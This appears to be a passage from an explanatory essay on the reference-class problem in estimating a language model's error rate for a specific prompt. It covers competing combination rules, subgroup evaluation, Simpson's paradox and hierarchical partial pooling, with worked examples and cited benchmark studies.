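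In a later version, Kyburg and Choh Man Teng used the smallest interval that covers both competing figures. In the dosage example, that interval is 20–30%, which still straddles the threshold. Using this interval also assumes that the combined rate lies between the two separate rates, which nothing in the table supports. Two features that each make errors more likely could make them more likely still when they occur together.

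Wallmann shows that Kyburg and Teng's handling of precision can also lead to a poor bet. A company orders 51% red balls for its urns, and its Taiwan division orders between 1% and 52%. Since 51% lies within that range, the rule uses the more precise figure even for an urn made in Taiwan, which leads to a bet on red. But nearly the whole range for Taiwan is below 50%, so black is surely the better bet.

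Bacchus and colleagues' method, *random worlds*, does not use reference classes. It starts with every possible way of distributing the relevant properties over a fixed number of individuals, keeps only the "worlds" that fit what is known, and treats these as equally likely. The probability that Fred will develop heart disease is the share of these worlds in which he does, in the limit as the number of individuals grows.

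When one class is clearly the right one, the random-worlds method usually gives Reichenbach's answer. When two classes compete, it combines their frequencies. Bacchus and colleagues prove a simple formula for classes that have almost no members in common. If 80% of each class has some property, the formula gives about 94% for someone in both, because it treats membership in each class as a separate piece of evidence for the property. If only 20% of Republicans and 20% of bankers are pacifists, it gives about 6% for a Republican banker, while Kyburg's rule gives 20%.

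### Thorn's class of pairs

Thorn reaches the same formula without assuming that the classes have little overlap. He proposes finding a reference class that is more specific than both competing classes and whose frequency we can calculate from theirs.

Take every pair consisting of one dosage question and one Portuguese prompt. The benchmark has 200 × 100 = 20,000 such pairs. Now keep only the pairs in which the model got both prompts wrong or both right. There are 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs of wrong answers and 160 × 70 = 11,200 pairs of right ones. The share of wrong pairs is therefore

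$$\frac{1{,}200}{1{,}200+11{,}200} \approx 9.7\% .$$

The target prompt is both a dosage question and a Portuguese prompt, so it can take either place in a pair. If we pair it with itself, the two outcomes agree because they are the same outcome, so the pair belongs to the class. Direct inference then gives a 9.7% probability that the target prompt fails.

For classes of any size, with frequencies $r_1$ and $r_2$, the sizes cancel out and the result is

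$$\frac{r_1r_2}{r_1r_2+(1-r_1)(1-r_2)} .$$

If one class has a frequency of 50%, it has no effect on the formula's result, which is just the frequency of the other class. Two frequencies above 50% give a result higher than both, and two below 50% give a result lower than both. For example, 20% and 30% combine to give 9.7%. Robert has a 60% chance of owning a car based on one class and a 40% chance based on the other, so his combined chance is exactly 50%.

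The calculation is arithmetic up to the 9.7%. The questionable step is treating the target, paired with itself, as a typical member of the class, because nearly all the other pairs are two different prompts that happened to have the same outcome. In *Computing Reference Classes*, another paper from the 1980s, Loui (2013) found the same class and formula within Kyburg's system and remarked that using it was "like making a kind of independence assumption".

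Wallmann and Williamson's derivation of the formula in *The Principal Principle and subjective Bayesianism* (2020) makes this easier to see. Suppose there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 30% chance that Fred's cancer will return. You believe these are unrelated, then learn that either both will happen or neither will. The probability of rain becomes 50%. Wallmann and Williamson think this is unreasonable if the 70% is a known physical chance and the 30% is only a weakly supported opinion, since the combined figure should then stay closer to 70%. The formula does not account for differences in the quality of the evidence.

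Thorn discusses a referee's further objection that if pairs are allowed, triples should be too. We could take one dosage question and two Portuguese prompts and keep the triples in which all three outcomes agree. That class is more specific than the class of pairs, and gives 4.4%. We could even pair the dosage questions with themselves, which would turn 20% into 5.9% without any new information. Thorn answers that for each such class there is a still more specific one that restores the original answer, and that a limit on the number of places will stop this back-and-forth at the right point. He admits that he has no direct argument for such a limit, only the indirect one that no direct inference would survive without it. One could instead conclude that specificity is a poor guide to relevance when it depends only on how someone defines a set.

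### Using the base rate

The philosopher John Pollock defended a rule that also uses the base rate, *a*. It assumes that the two features are independent among the errors and also among the correct answers. That is, among the prompts the model got wrong, dosage questions are no more or less likely than other questions to be in Portuguese, and the same is true among the prompts it got right.

Of the 200 wrong answers in the benchmark, 40 are to dosage questions and 30 are to Portuguese prompts. If the two features are independent among the wrong answers, we should expect 40 × 30 / 200 = 6 to have both. Of the 1,800 correct answers, 160 are to dosage questions and 70 are to Portuguese prompts, so if the features are independent there too, we should expect 160 × 70 / 1,800 ≈ 6.2 to have both. The estimated error rate for dosage questions in Portuguese is therefore 6/12.2, or about 49%.

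To get the general formula, let the benchmark have *N* prompts and the two classes $n_1$ and $n_2$. The expected number of wrong answers with both features is $(r_1n_1)(r_2n_2)/(aN)$, and the expected number of right ones is $(1-r_1)n_1(1-r_2)n_2/((1-a)N)$. When we divide the first by the sum of the two, the factor $n_1n_2/N$ cancels, and after some rearranging we are left with

$$\frac{r_1r_2(1-a)}{a(1-r_1-r_2)+r_1r_2} .$$

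In *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock argues that it is reasonable to assume the features are independent until we have information to the contrary. He supports this with a counting argument that, in a very large population, almost all combinations of sets with the given frequencies have a frequency in the overlap very close to the formula's value.

### Why 9.7% and 49%?

The rules start from the same two frequencies but lead to opposite decisions. At 9.7%, the expected loss from sending the reply without review is about €1.94, so the company should skip the €5 review. At 49%, the expected loss is about €9.82, so it should pay for the review.

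The reason the two rules differ is easier to see with odds, the expected number of errors per correct answer. Rates of 20% and 30% correspond to odds of 1/4 and 3/7. Thorn's formula multiplies these to get 3/28. The base-rate rule then divides by the odds for the whole benchmark, 1/9, to get 27/28, or almost even odds. If the base rate is 50%, its odds are 1, so the division changes nothing and the two rules agree.

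| Base rate | Estimate from 20% and 30% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 9.7% |

Under Thorn's rule, a 20% error rate is evidence that the model will answer the target prompt correctly, because 20% is less than 50%. Under the base-rate rule, it is evidence of an error, because 20% is twice the base rate. If the base rate were also 20%, knowing that the prompt is about a dosage would make no difference, and the base-rate rule would return the 30% error rate for Portuguese.

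For a benchmark like this one, the base-rate rule seems to measure the evidence from the right starting point. The first three rows of the table are also enough to check Thorn's rule. The model got 170 of the 1,900 prompts in languages other than Portuguese wrong, or 8.9%. Thorn's rule combines that with the 20% error rate for dosage questions and gives a 2.4% probability of error for a dosage question in one of those languages. For a dosage question in Portuguese, it gives 9.7%. But the model gets 20% of all dosage questions wrong, so the true rates for the two groups can't both be below 20%. The base-rate rule gives 18% and 49%, for a weighted average of about 20%, since few of the dosage questions are in Portuguese.

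Thorn could reply that anyone who knows the language of every prompt in the benchmark has more information than his rule assumes. He recommends his formula when a person's relevant information is limited to the two frequencies, and he stresses that it gives a rational degree of confidence, not an estimate of the frequency in the overlap. He also accepts that the base rate can matter. For instance, if two classes together make up the whole population, and the frequency is 50% in each class but two-thirds in the population, the frequency in the overlap must be zero. This defence is fair, but it leaves the rule with little use here, because testers usually publish the base rate first.

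Thorn's objections to Pollock are partly about extreme base rates. If the base rate is 1% and each of two classes has a frequency of 50%, Pollock's formula gives 99%, which Thorn finds peculiar. It seems less peculiar given that each feature raises the odds 99-fold, so the two together should raise them 99 × 99-fold if they are independent. Thorn's better objection is that Pollock takes the base rate over the set of all objects, where almost any property is extremely rare. Pollock could answer that *Probable Probabilities* uses a base rate relative to background knowledge, and someone with a benchmark knows at least that the object is a prompt.

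But then somebody has to choose how wide the background is. Suppose the testers add 2,000 easy sums in English to the benchmark and the model gets them all right. The base rate falls to 5%, and the estimate for a dosage question in Portuguese rises from 49% to 67%. The model hasn't become worse at dosage questions or at Portuguese, but the independence assumption has changed. The sums are correct answers with neither feature, so adding them makes the two features tend to occur together among the correct answers. The assumption can't be true of both versions of the benchmark, and without data on the overlap, it is hard to say which, if either, it fits.

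The effect of a prompt's language may also depend on its topic. The Portuguese prompts might have a high error rate mainly because many of them ask about Brazilian law, in which case asking a medical question in Portuguese would add little risk. Or the model might misread decimal commas, which would matter more for dosages than for almost anything else.

The ten prompts in the cell offer some evidence. A true rate of 49% would produce two or fewer errors only about 6% of the time, while a rate of 9.7% would produce two or more about 25% of the time. The data therefore fit Thorn's 9.7% somewhat better, even though his reasoning looks worse, but they fit the plain 20% better still.

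Thorn also objects that when the population is large, Pollock's argument makes us almost certain of the rate in the overlap, even though no one has measured it. Pollock can reply that the inference is provisional and gives way to data. But a company that accepted the near-certainty would see no need to collect data. Perhaps it is safest to treat the 49% as a warning that two risk factors may compound, and to measure the actual rate. Roth and Tolbert defend using statistical tools to combine many classes when someone makes many predictions at once, but they also say that such tools can't settle an individual case.

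### Writing the missing prompts

Reichenbach thought that no formula would help. According to Thorn, he held that when two classes conflict and we know nothing about their intersection, the only option is to gather more data on it.

For people, this advice is often hard to follow. An insurer who wants to know how consumptive Englishmen fare in Madeira has to find enough of them and wait years for the results. Wallmann says that in personalised medicine, even the narrowest group with reliable statistics is often too broad to be useful for diagnosis.

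Testers can quickly write more dosage questions in Portuguese, and the model will answer them in minutes. They wouldn't need many to choose between the two formulas, because one predicts about 10 errors in 100 new prompts and the other about 49. They would need more if the error rate were close to the 25% threshold. If the model gets 20% of the new prompts wrong, it takes about 250 prompts for the upper end of a 95% interval to fall just below 25%.

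Marking the answers takes the most time. If a pharmacist charges €5 to check each one, 250 answers cost €1,250. At a true rate of 20%, sending replies without review saves the company only €1 per reply compared with reviewing them all, so it would recover the cost of the test after 1,250 dosage questions in Portuguese. That may well be worthwhile for a large company, but not for a user with one question.

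The new prompts also form a class that somebody chose. The testers might translate the English dosage questions already in the benchmark, ask a pharmacist to invent some, or collect real messages from patients. Suppose the model gets 12% of the translations wrong and 28% of the patients' messages. An error rate of 12% would mean answering the target prompt without review, while 28% would mean sending it to the pharmacist. The patients' messages are the better guide here, since a patient typed the target prompt. But the patients who agreed to share their messages may write more carefully than she does, or live in Portugal while she lives in Brazil.

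As with the original benchmark, direct inference requires the new prompts to be a fair sample of the dosage questions that people type in Portuguese. Adding five hundred more translations would give a more precise error rate for translations, but it wouldn't make the sample fair.

Reichenbach's original rule is also weaker when testers can write prompts to order. In Venn's cases, the narrowing stopped when the data ran out, and that determined the class. Testers can always get reliable statistics for a narrower class, so under the rule they would keep narrowing until they reached the exact wording of a single prompt and could only run it again. They will probably stop before that, when the money runs out or when they can't think of another feature that seems to matter.

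## Does dividing the benchmark into subgroups settle the question?

Testers can often improve on the headline score without writing new prompts. They sort the existing prompts by topic, language, difficulty or type of user, and report an error frequency for each group. This is stratified, or disaggregated, evaluation, and each non-overlapping group is a *stratum*. In the dosage example, dividing by topic gives an error frequency of 20% for dosage questions and 8.9% for all other prompts.

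Survey researchers use strata for a different purpose, to make a total more precise. A pollster who knows that a tenth of voters live in villages can make sure that a tenth of her sample does too, instead of leaving it to chance. Testers who draw *n* prompts from a large pool can do the same with topics. If stratum *h* makes up a share $w_h$ of the pool and has an error rate $r_h$, and the overall error rate is *r*, the variance of the overall error frequency is

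$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h w_h\,r_h(1-r_h) = \frac{r(1-r)}{n} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_h w_h(r_h-r)^2 .$$

The term $r(1-r)/n$ is the variance for a simple random sample, so the more the strata differ, the more stratifying reduces the variance. For 2,000 prompts divided into dosage questions and others, the standard error falls only from 0.671 to 0.667 percentage points. Even a large reduction would only make the 10% estimate more precise, which wouldn't help someone who already knows that her prompt is about a dosage.

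She needs a separate figure for dosage questions, so the testers need enough prompts from each subgroup, even those that are rare in the pool. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a system that sorts the prompts of 54 existing benchmarks into shared categories. To compare models, its developers took up to 150 prompts from each narrow category in each answer format, so that the largest categories wouldn't dominate the sample.

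### How much do subgroups differ?

Some subgroup scores differ greatly from the overall score. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) reports results on the college physics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. The small model Qwen3-0.6B answered 24.5% of the questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would achieve, but 56.5% of those on quantum mechanics. The larger Qwen3-1.7B did better overall, at 34.3%, but worse on quantum mechanics, at 34.8%.

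These percentages fit 13 and 8 correct answers out of 23. The smaller model's 95% interval, about 37% to 74%, excludes its overall score but overlaps heavily with the larger model's interval of 19% to 55%. Some of the other reversals are based on even fewer questions. Qwen3-4B beat the much larger Qwen3-14B on electromagnetism by 83.3% to 66.7%, which fits 5 and 4 correct answers out of 6.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a single score, Harmony, for how well an overall result represents the subgroups. Each of the *k* subgroups gets a weight that shrinks as its accuracy $a_i$ moves away from the overall accuracy $\mu$:

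$$p_i \propto w_i \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right), \qquad \text{Harmony} = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\log p_i .$$

Harmony is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to 0 when one subgroup has nearly all the weight. Across the Qwen3 models, it averaged 0.85 for college biology and 0.75 for college physics. But the scale *b* normally comes from the spread of the subgroups' results, so if every subgroup's distance from the average doubled, *b* would double too and Harmony would stay the same. A low score is a useful warning, but a user can't tell from it how far her subgroup might be from the headline figure.

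*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* has much larger subgroups. It compares 15 models on 32,954 English prompts. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracies were within 5 points of each other, the median overall gap was 1.24 points. The paper then averaged the size of each pair's gap across subjects, ignoring which model was ahead, and the median rose to 4.70 points. Across types of skill, it was 5.02. Some of this increase comes from the method itself, because gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel and chance differences raise the average. It is easier to interpret the finding that 29.5% of all pairs changed order between science and "art and sports".

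Rankings based on people's preferences also change with the topic. On the website LMArena, users see two models' replies to their prompt and vote for the better one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 of these votes on 53 models into 53 categories. In some categories, such as home maintenance, the models' ranking correlated with the overall ranking at over 0.93, but for data processing and analysis the correlation was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in maths.

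A win on LMArena doesn't always mean the answer was correct, though. On maths questions where two other language models marked the same reply as the only correct one, voters chose that reply only 74% of the time.

Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, divided prompts by type of user. They had one model rephrase questions about people's incomes as though a white man, a white woman, a black man or a black woman had asked them, and had a second, small model answer. The second model's accuracy was 60% on the black woman's versions, 70% on the white man's and the white woman's, and 75% on the black man's. This is weak evidence about real users, because a model invented all four ways of writing. These subgroups are also hard to apply, since a company often doesn't know who is typing.

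### Subgroups chosen after the results

Testers who look through many subgroups will find some with high error frequencies by chance. Suppose they divide 500 prompts into 20 subgroups of 25, and the true error rate in every subgroup is 10%. There is an 87% chance that at least one subgroup has five or more errors, a frequency of 20% or higher. The testers might report the worst subgroup as a weakness of the model, but a new set of 25 prompts of the same kind would probably show a frequency nearer 10%.

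Jung and colleagues had 2,809 combinations of model and category to look through, from 53 models and 53 categories. A test at the usual 5% level would flag about 140 of them even if no model's strength depended on the topic. Testing so many combinations can't explain minimax-m1's record in maths, however. It had 138 wins and 30 losses, a win rate more than eight standard errors from its rate in the other categories.

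The quantum mechanics result is harder to judge. Uzunoğlu and colleagues grouped questions on which a model gave similar probabilities to the possible next tokens, and had a language model name the groups afterwards. If the answer is longer than one token, the calculation also uses the correct answer, so a user with a new physics question might need to know its answer to tell which group it belongs to. As a check, they grouped questions by their text alone, and the resulting Harmony scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the original ones. This supports their overall findings but not the figure for any particular subgroup.

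Stratifying by difficulty is awkward for a similar reason. If "hard" means that most models get a prompt wrong, testers can label a prompt only after marking replies to it, and nobody has marked replies to the target prompt. A pharmacist could judge its difficulty in advance, but the prompts she considers hard might not be the ones most models get wrong.

Testers can avoid most of these problems by choosing the subgroups before they see any results, or by searching for subgroups in one half of the benchmark and measuring them in the other. The second method halves the data for every subgroup.

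### Simpson's paradox

One model can have a lower error rate than another in every subgroup and still have a higher error rate overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It can't happen when two models answer the same prompts with the same weights, because the difference between their totals is then

$$r_B - r_A = \sum_h w_h\,(r_{B,h}-r_{A,h}),$$

and if every term in the sum is positive, so is the total. It can happen in usage logs, where people send different prompts to different models. In this invented case, clinics mostly use model A and the general public mostly uses model B.

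| | Errors on dosage questions | Errors on other prompts | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 160 of 800 (20%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |
| Model B | 50 of 200 (25%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

On these figures, someone with a dosage question should prefer model A, although its overall result is worse. But a further division could reverse the order again. If model B had received a much larger share of its dosage questions in Portuguese than model A, it might be better both at those questions and at dosage questions in other languages.

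Comparisons between languages can go wrong in the same way. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 76.1% of the questions in KMMLU, a Korean test modelled on MMLU, are about science, technology and mathematics, while more than half of MMLU's are about the humanities and social science. A model that was equally good in both languages on every subject could still score differently on the two tests.

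### Two correct reports

Suppose that the testers in the dosage example publish one report by topic and another by language. The full counts are as follows.

| | Portuguese | Other languages | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage questions | 2 of 10 (20%) | 38 of 190 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Other topics | 28 of 90 (31%) | 132 of 1,710 (7.7%) | 160 of 1,800 (8.9%) |
| All topics | 30 of 100 (30%) | 170 of 1,900 (8.9%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |

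The topic report is the right-hand column, and the language report is the bottom row. Both are correct, and with the right weights both average to the headline 10%. The topic report gives 20% for the target prompt and the language report gives 30%, but each report puts the prompt in exactly one stratum, so someone who reads only one report won't notice the conflict.

Classes can overlap even when testers divide prompts only by subject. BenchHub allows a prompt to have several subject labels, so a question about the history of a medicine might count as both science and humanities. The labels can also be wrong. BenchHub's automatic classifier got the subject right 87.1% of the time in a validation test, so a company that sorted its users' prompts this way would put some in the wrong class.

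### Salmon's homogeneous classes

Wesley Salmon's ideal of a homogeneous class would settle the matter if anyone could find one. A class *R* is homogeneous for an outcome *T* if no further division makes a difference to the frequency. That is,

$$\mathrm{freq}(T \mid R \cap C) = \mathrm{freq}(T \mid R)$$

for every feature *C* that someone could use to divide the class without already knowing the outcomes. If the dosage questions were homogeneous, with an error rate of 20%, that rate would hold for the Portuguese ones, the ones about children and the ones that give a weight in pounds. The user could stop narrowing.

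An incident that Roth and Tolbert discuss comes close to this ideal. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, was a member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few of the members were, so she probably took him for an attendant. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin did not. The share of attendants among people out of uniform was zero, and it would stay zero in any subgroup of them, whether divided by race or anything else.

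With an error rate of 20%, testers can't be so sure that the class is homogeneous. They could divide the 200 dosage questions in half, say by whether the question names a brand, and compare the error frequencies. If the true rates were 16% and 24%, a standard test would miss the difference about 70% of the time. A larger benchmark would reveal smaller differences, but it could still miss very small ones, and there would always be features that nobody had thought to test. So no finite set of tests can show that a class is homogeneous, although a single feature can be enough to show that it isn't.

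In the dosage example, the error frequency for dosage questions is 20% both in Portuguese and in other languages, so language seems to make no difference to them. Topic does seem to matter among the Portuguese prompts, where the frequency is 20% for dosage questions and 31% for the rest. By Salmon's standard, these counts suggest that the dosage questions are the better class, so the answer would be 20%.

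This relies on only ten prompts. If the true error rate for dosage questions in Portuguese were 30%, the model would make two or fewer errors in ten about 38% of the time. The counts are therefore compatible with either the Portuguese prompts or the dosage questions being homogeneous. The two classes can't both be homogeneous if their true rates are 20% and 30%, because the ten prompts belong to both and would need to have both rates.

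### Running out of prompts

Testers might try to get closer to a homogeneous class by dividing the benchmark by every feature that could matter. Twelve yes-or-no features, such as whether a prompt is in Portuguese, concerns a child or contains a decimal, make 2¹² = 4,096 cells. A benchmark of 2,000 prompts would leave at least 2,096 cells empty. An average of 100 prompts per cell would take 409,600 prompts, and every further feature would double that number.

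Large collections have the same problem. BenchHub has about 839,000 prompts, but its 64 narrow subjects, three types of skill, two cultural labels, five answer formats and ten languages make 19,200 possible combinations, with an average of about 44 prompts each. When Jung and colleagues divided the LMArena prompts, more clusters gave more specific topics but wider intervals. They compromised on 400 clusters, which they then grouped into the 53 categories. Each cluster has about 340 votes on average, and since each vote involves two of the 53 models, a typical model has only about 13 votes per cluster.

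The cell that matches the target prompt has ten prompts. For an observed frequency $\hat r$ in *n* prompts, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed frequency, when the standard error is the one that the true rate would imply. For 2 errors in 10, the interval is about 6% to 51%. (The 3–56% in the discussion of Kyburg's procedure comes from a more cautious method.) It includes the 10%, 20% and 30% of the larger classes, and even the 9.7% and 49% from the two formulas for combining them. With 20 errors in 100 prompts, it would be 13% to 29%, which would exclude both 10% and 30%.

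The larger strata provide enough evidence to settle whether the user should keep the headline figure. The gap between dosage questions and other topics is nearly four standard errors, and the gap between Portuguese and other languages is more than four. Anyone who knows that the target prompt is a dosage question or is in Portuguese therefore has good reason to drop the 10%, as the rules that favour more specific classes recommend, because the whole benchmark contains both classes. But the two classes overlap and neither contains the other, so only evidence about the cell they share could decide between 20% and 30%. If the testers can't write more prompts for that cell, they will have to use evidence from related cells.

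## Does a hierarchical model settle it?

The usual way to use evidence from related cells is *partial pooling*, which estimates a small group's rate from a weighted mix of its own data and data from related groups. For dosage questions in Portuguese, the estimate would fall between the cell's own rate of two errors in ten prompts and the rate of some larger class. Partial pooling relies on a hierarchical model, a statistical model with one level for the prompts within each cell and another for how error rates differ between cells.

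### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial is the simplest hierarchical model for counts of errors. Each cell *j* has an unknown true error rate $\theta_j$, and the testers see $k_j$ errors in $n_j$ prompts:

$$k_j \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n_j,\theta_j), \qquad \theta_j \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(m\mu,\; m(1-\mu)\big).$$

The binomial part models the prompts in a cell as tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta_j$. The beta part models the true rates across cells as draws from a distribution between 0 and 1 with average $\mu$. The larger *m* is, the more tightly the rates cluster around $\mu$.

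Bayes' rule then combines the group's curve with the cell's own counts. The result is another beta curve, in which each error has added 1 to the first number in the brackets and each correct answer has added 1 to the second. For a cell with *k* errors in *n* prompts, the average of the new curve is

$$\frac{k+m\mu}{n+m}.$$

The group therefore has the same effect as adding *m* prompts with an error rate of $\mu$ to the cell. If *m* is 20, the estimate for a cell of ten prompts is a weighted average, with one-third of the weight on the cell's own frequency and two-thirds on the group's rate.

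The testers can take $\mu$ from the group's overall frequency and estimate *m* from how much the cells' frequencies differ. Suppose the 200 dosage questions include ten in each of twenty languages. If the true error rate were 20% in every language, luck alone would give the twenty frequencies a standard deviation of about 12.6 points. If the observed standard deviation is 15.1 points, the excess suggests that the true rates differ between languages. Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves a standard deviation of about 8.7 points for the true rates. Since the variance of the beta curve is $\mu(1-\mu)/(m+1)$, *m* is about 20. If the observed standard deviation had been 20 points, *m* would have been only 5, and the estimate for each language would have depended mostly on its own frequency.

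Twenty cells don't determine *m* very precisely. Changing the observed variance by one standard error either way would put *m* anywhere from about 9 to infinity, and at infinity every language gets 20%. A more thorough approach is to put prior distributions on the beta curve's two parameters and average over all the values that fit the data reasonably well. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) does this for accuracies on a set of tasks.

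### Four groups, four estimates

To use the formula, the testers have to choose what to pool towards. They could pool the cell of Portuguese dosage questions towards the average for all cells in the benchmark, for the dosage cells or for the Portuguese cells. They could also pool it towards the base-rate rule's 49%, which amounts to adding the effects of topic and language in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). To keep the comparison simple, *m* is 20 throughout, although in practice each group would have its own value.

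| Pooled towards | Group's rate | Estimate for the cell | Expected loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 10% | 13% | €2.67 |
| Dosage questions | 20% | 20% | €4.00 |
| Portuguese prompts | 30% | 27% | €5.33 |
| Both effects added | 49% | 39% | €7.88 |

A review costs €5, so the company should send the reply straight out if it uses either of the top two rows, and send it to the pharmacist if it uses either of the bottom two. It now has to choose a grouping instead of a reference class. The estimates are closer together than the groups' rates because they all share the evidence from the ten prompts, but they still lead to opposite decisions.

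The weight *m* can also affect the estimate. If the testers pool towards the Portuguese prompts, the estimate is above the company's 25% threshold only when *m* is more than 10. If they pool towards the dosage questions, the estimate is 20% whatever *m* is, because the dosage questions and the cell both have a frequency of 20%.

Pooling also makes the result look more certain. The 95% interval for the cell alone is about 6% to 51%, and pooling towards the dosage questions narrows it to about 8% to 36%. The extra precision is genuine if dosage questions in other languages are a good guide to those in Portuguese, but the interval doesn't account for the possibility that they aren't.

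### Which other cases?

Pooling rests on exchangeability, the condition that let Karl's teacher apply one failure rate to all her students. Here the cells' error rates have to meet it, so before seeing any results, the testers must be just as willing to bet on any rearrangement of them. For three languages, this means that

$$\Pr(\theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3)=\Pr(\theta_2,\theta_3,\theta_1)$$

for every set of values, and likewise for every other order. In other words, nothing the testers know gives them a reason to expect a higher rate in one language than in another.

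That is often false. If they suspect that decimal commas cause errors, perhaps they should pool Portuguese with German, which also uses them, and leave English out. But Portuguese is much closer to Spanish in vocabulary, so a language model that has learned medical terms in one may do well in the other. These facts suggest different groups, just as each fact about John Smith put him in a different table of deaths.

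The statistician Bradley Efron phrases the question as "Which others?" in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, and gives an example in which a simple feature, age, helps to answer it. Doctors have measured the kidney function of 157 healthy volunteers and want to predict that of a potential donor aged 55. The only 55-year-old volunteer scored −0.01, but a straight line fitted to all 157 scores, which tend to fall with age, gives −1.46 at 55. Most statisticians would use the line, because it draws on all the volunteers while adjusting for the known difference in age.

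Testers can do the same with error rates. If they think that language models do better in languages with more training text, they can fit a line relating error rate to the amount of training text, and pool each cell towards the line instead of towards an average. They then need to assume only that the departures from the line are exchangeable, which is more plausible than assuming that the raw rates are. But they still have to choose which features to include. If the decimal comma causes errors and they leave it out, the pooled estimate for Portuguese will be too low.

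### Nested and crossed groups

Groups don't conflict when they are *nested*, with each cell belonging to one topic and each topic to one broader subject. A tester can pool the cell towards its topic and the topic towards its subject, much as Venn could narrow from animals to men to Englishmen. But topic and language are *crossed*, because every topic can occur in every language. A cell then belongs to both a topic and a language, and neither contains the other.

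A hierarchical model can include both parents. For topic *t* and language *l*, it sets the log-odds of an error to

$$\log\frac{\theta_{tl}}{1-\theta_{tl}} = a + u_t + w_l + v_{tl}.$$

Here *a* is the starting level for the whole benchmark, $u_t$ is the effect of the topic, $w_l$ is the effect of the language, and $v_{tl}$ is the interaction, the effect specific to that topic in that language. Setting the interaction to zero gives about 49% for dosage questions in Portuguese, as the base-rate rule did. This seems better than choosing one parent, since it uses everything the testers know about both.

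But the interaction could be large. Decimal commas could push the rate above 49%, and a concentration of Portuguese prompts on Brazilian law would mean it is much lower. Only the ten prompts in the cell are direct evidence about the interaction. The full counts by topic and language suggest that the combination multiplies the odds of an error by about 0.19, relative to what the separate effects predict. But the 95% interval for that factor runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.97, so the interaction could be almost absent or very large.

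The prior for the interaction therefore strongly affects the answer. Suppose this prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, and the testers vary its standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of the interaction | Typical change in the odds | Estimated error rate for the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 40% |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 30% |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 24% |

(With no interaction the result is 50% instead of 49% because the effects of topic and language now come from a fit to all the counts, including those in the cell.)

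The testers don't have to guess this standard deviation. If the benchmark has ten topics and twenty languages, it has 200 interactions, and the testers can estimate their typical size from the data. This is a good answer to the objection that the prior is arbitrary, but it assumes that the interaction between dosages and Portuguese is exchangeable with, say, the one between history and Korean. Someone who suspects that the decimal comma causes errors has a specific reason to doubt that assumption, because dosage questions nearly always involve numbers and history questions often don't.

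### A universe of agent tests

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fit a model with both nested and crossed groups to tests of agents. Their main data are 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, by 54 language models and 13 *scaffolds*, the software that gives a language model its tools and turns its replies into actions. Tasks are nested within benchmarks, while language models and scaffolds are crossed. Many combinations are missing, and no benchmark uses more than three scaffolds.

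They estimate a *universe score* for each language model, the part of its performance that should persist across new tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds like those in the data. The word "universe" comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing, and it makes the choice of a reference class explicit. An analyst has to state which tasks and conditions a score should generalise over before calculating how reliable it is. For ranking language models on one benchmark, with $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, the formula is

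$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}} .$$

$\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between language models that persists across conditions. $\sigma_{IM}^2$ reflects how much their relative performance changes from task to task, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ reflects how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the terms containing $\sigma_{IM}^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, but not the one containing $\sigma_{MA}^2$. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

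If we instead rank complete systems, each a language model with a particular scaffold, the reliability on the nine benchmarks ranges from 0.935 to 0.994. For language models alone, it ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. Both ranges come from the same runs, but a good match between a model and a scaffold counts as part of the performance when ranking systems and as noise when ranking models.

The study also runs into the interaction problem. Few combinations of task, language model and scaffold have repeated runs, so Hardy and colleagues can't separate the three-way interaction from luck, and put both in the remainder. They warn that when two parts of the data share no models or scaffolds, a prior will still produce a comparison between them, but without empirical support. The universe score is also an average over conditions, so it could help someone choose a language model for general use without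 showing how well that model will do on a particular task.

### How much comes from the prior?

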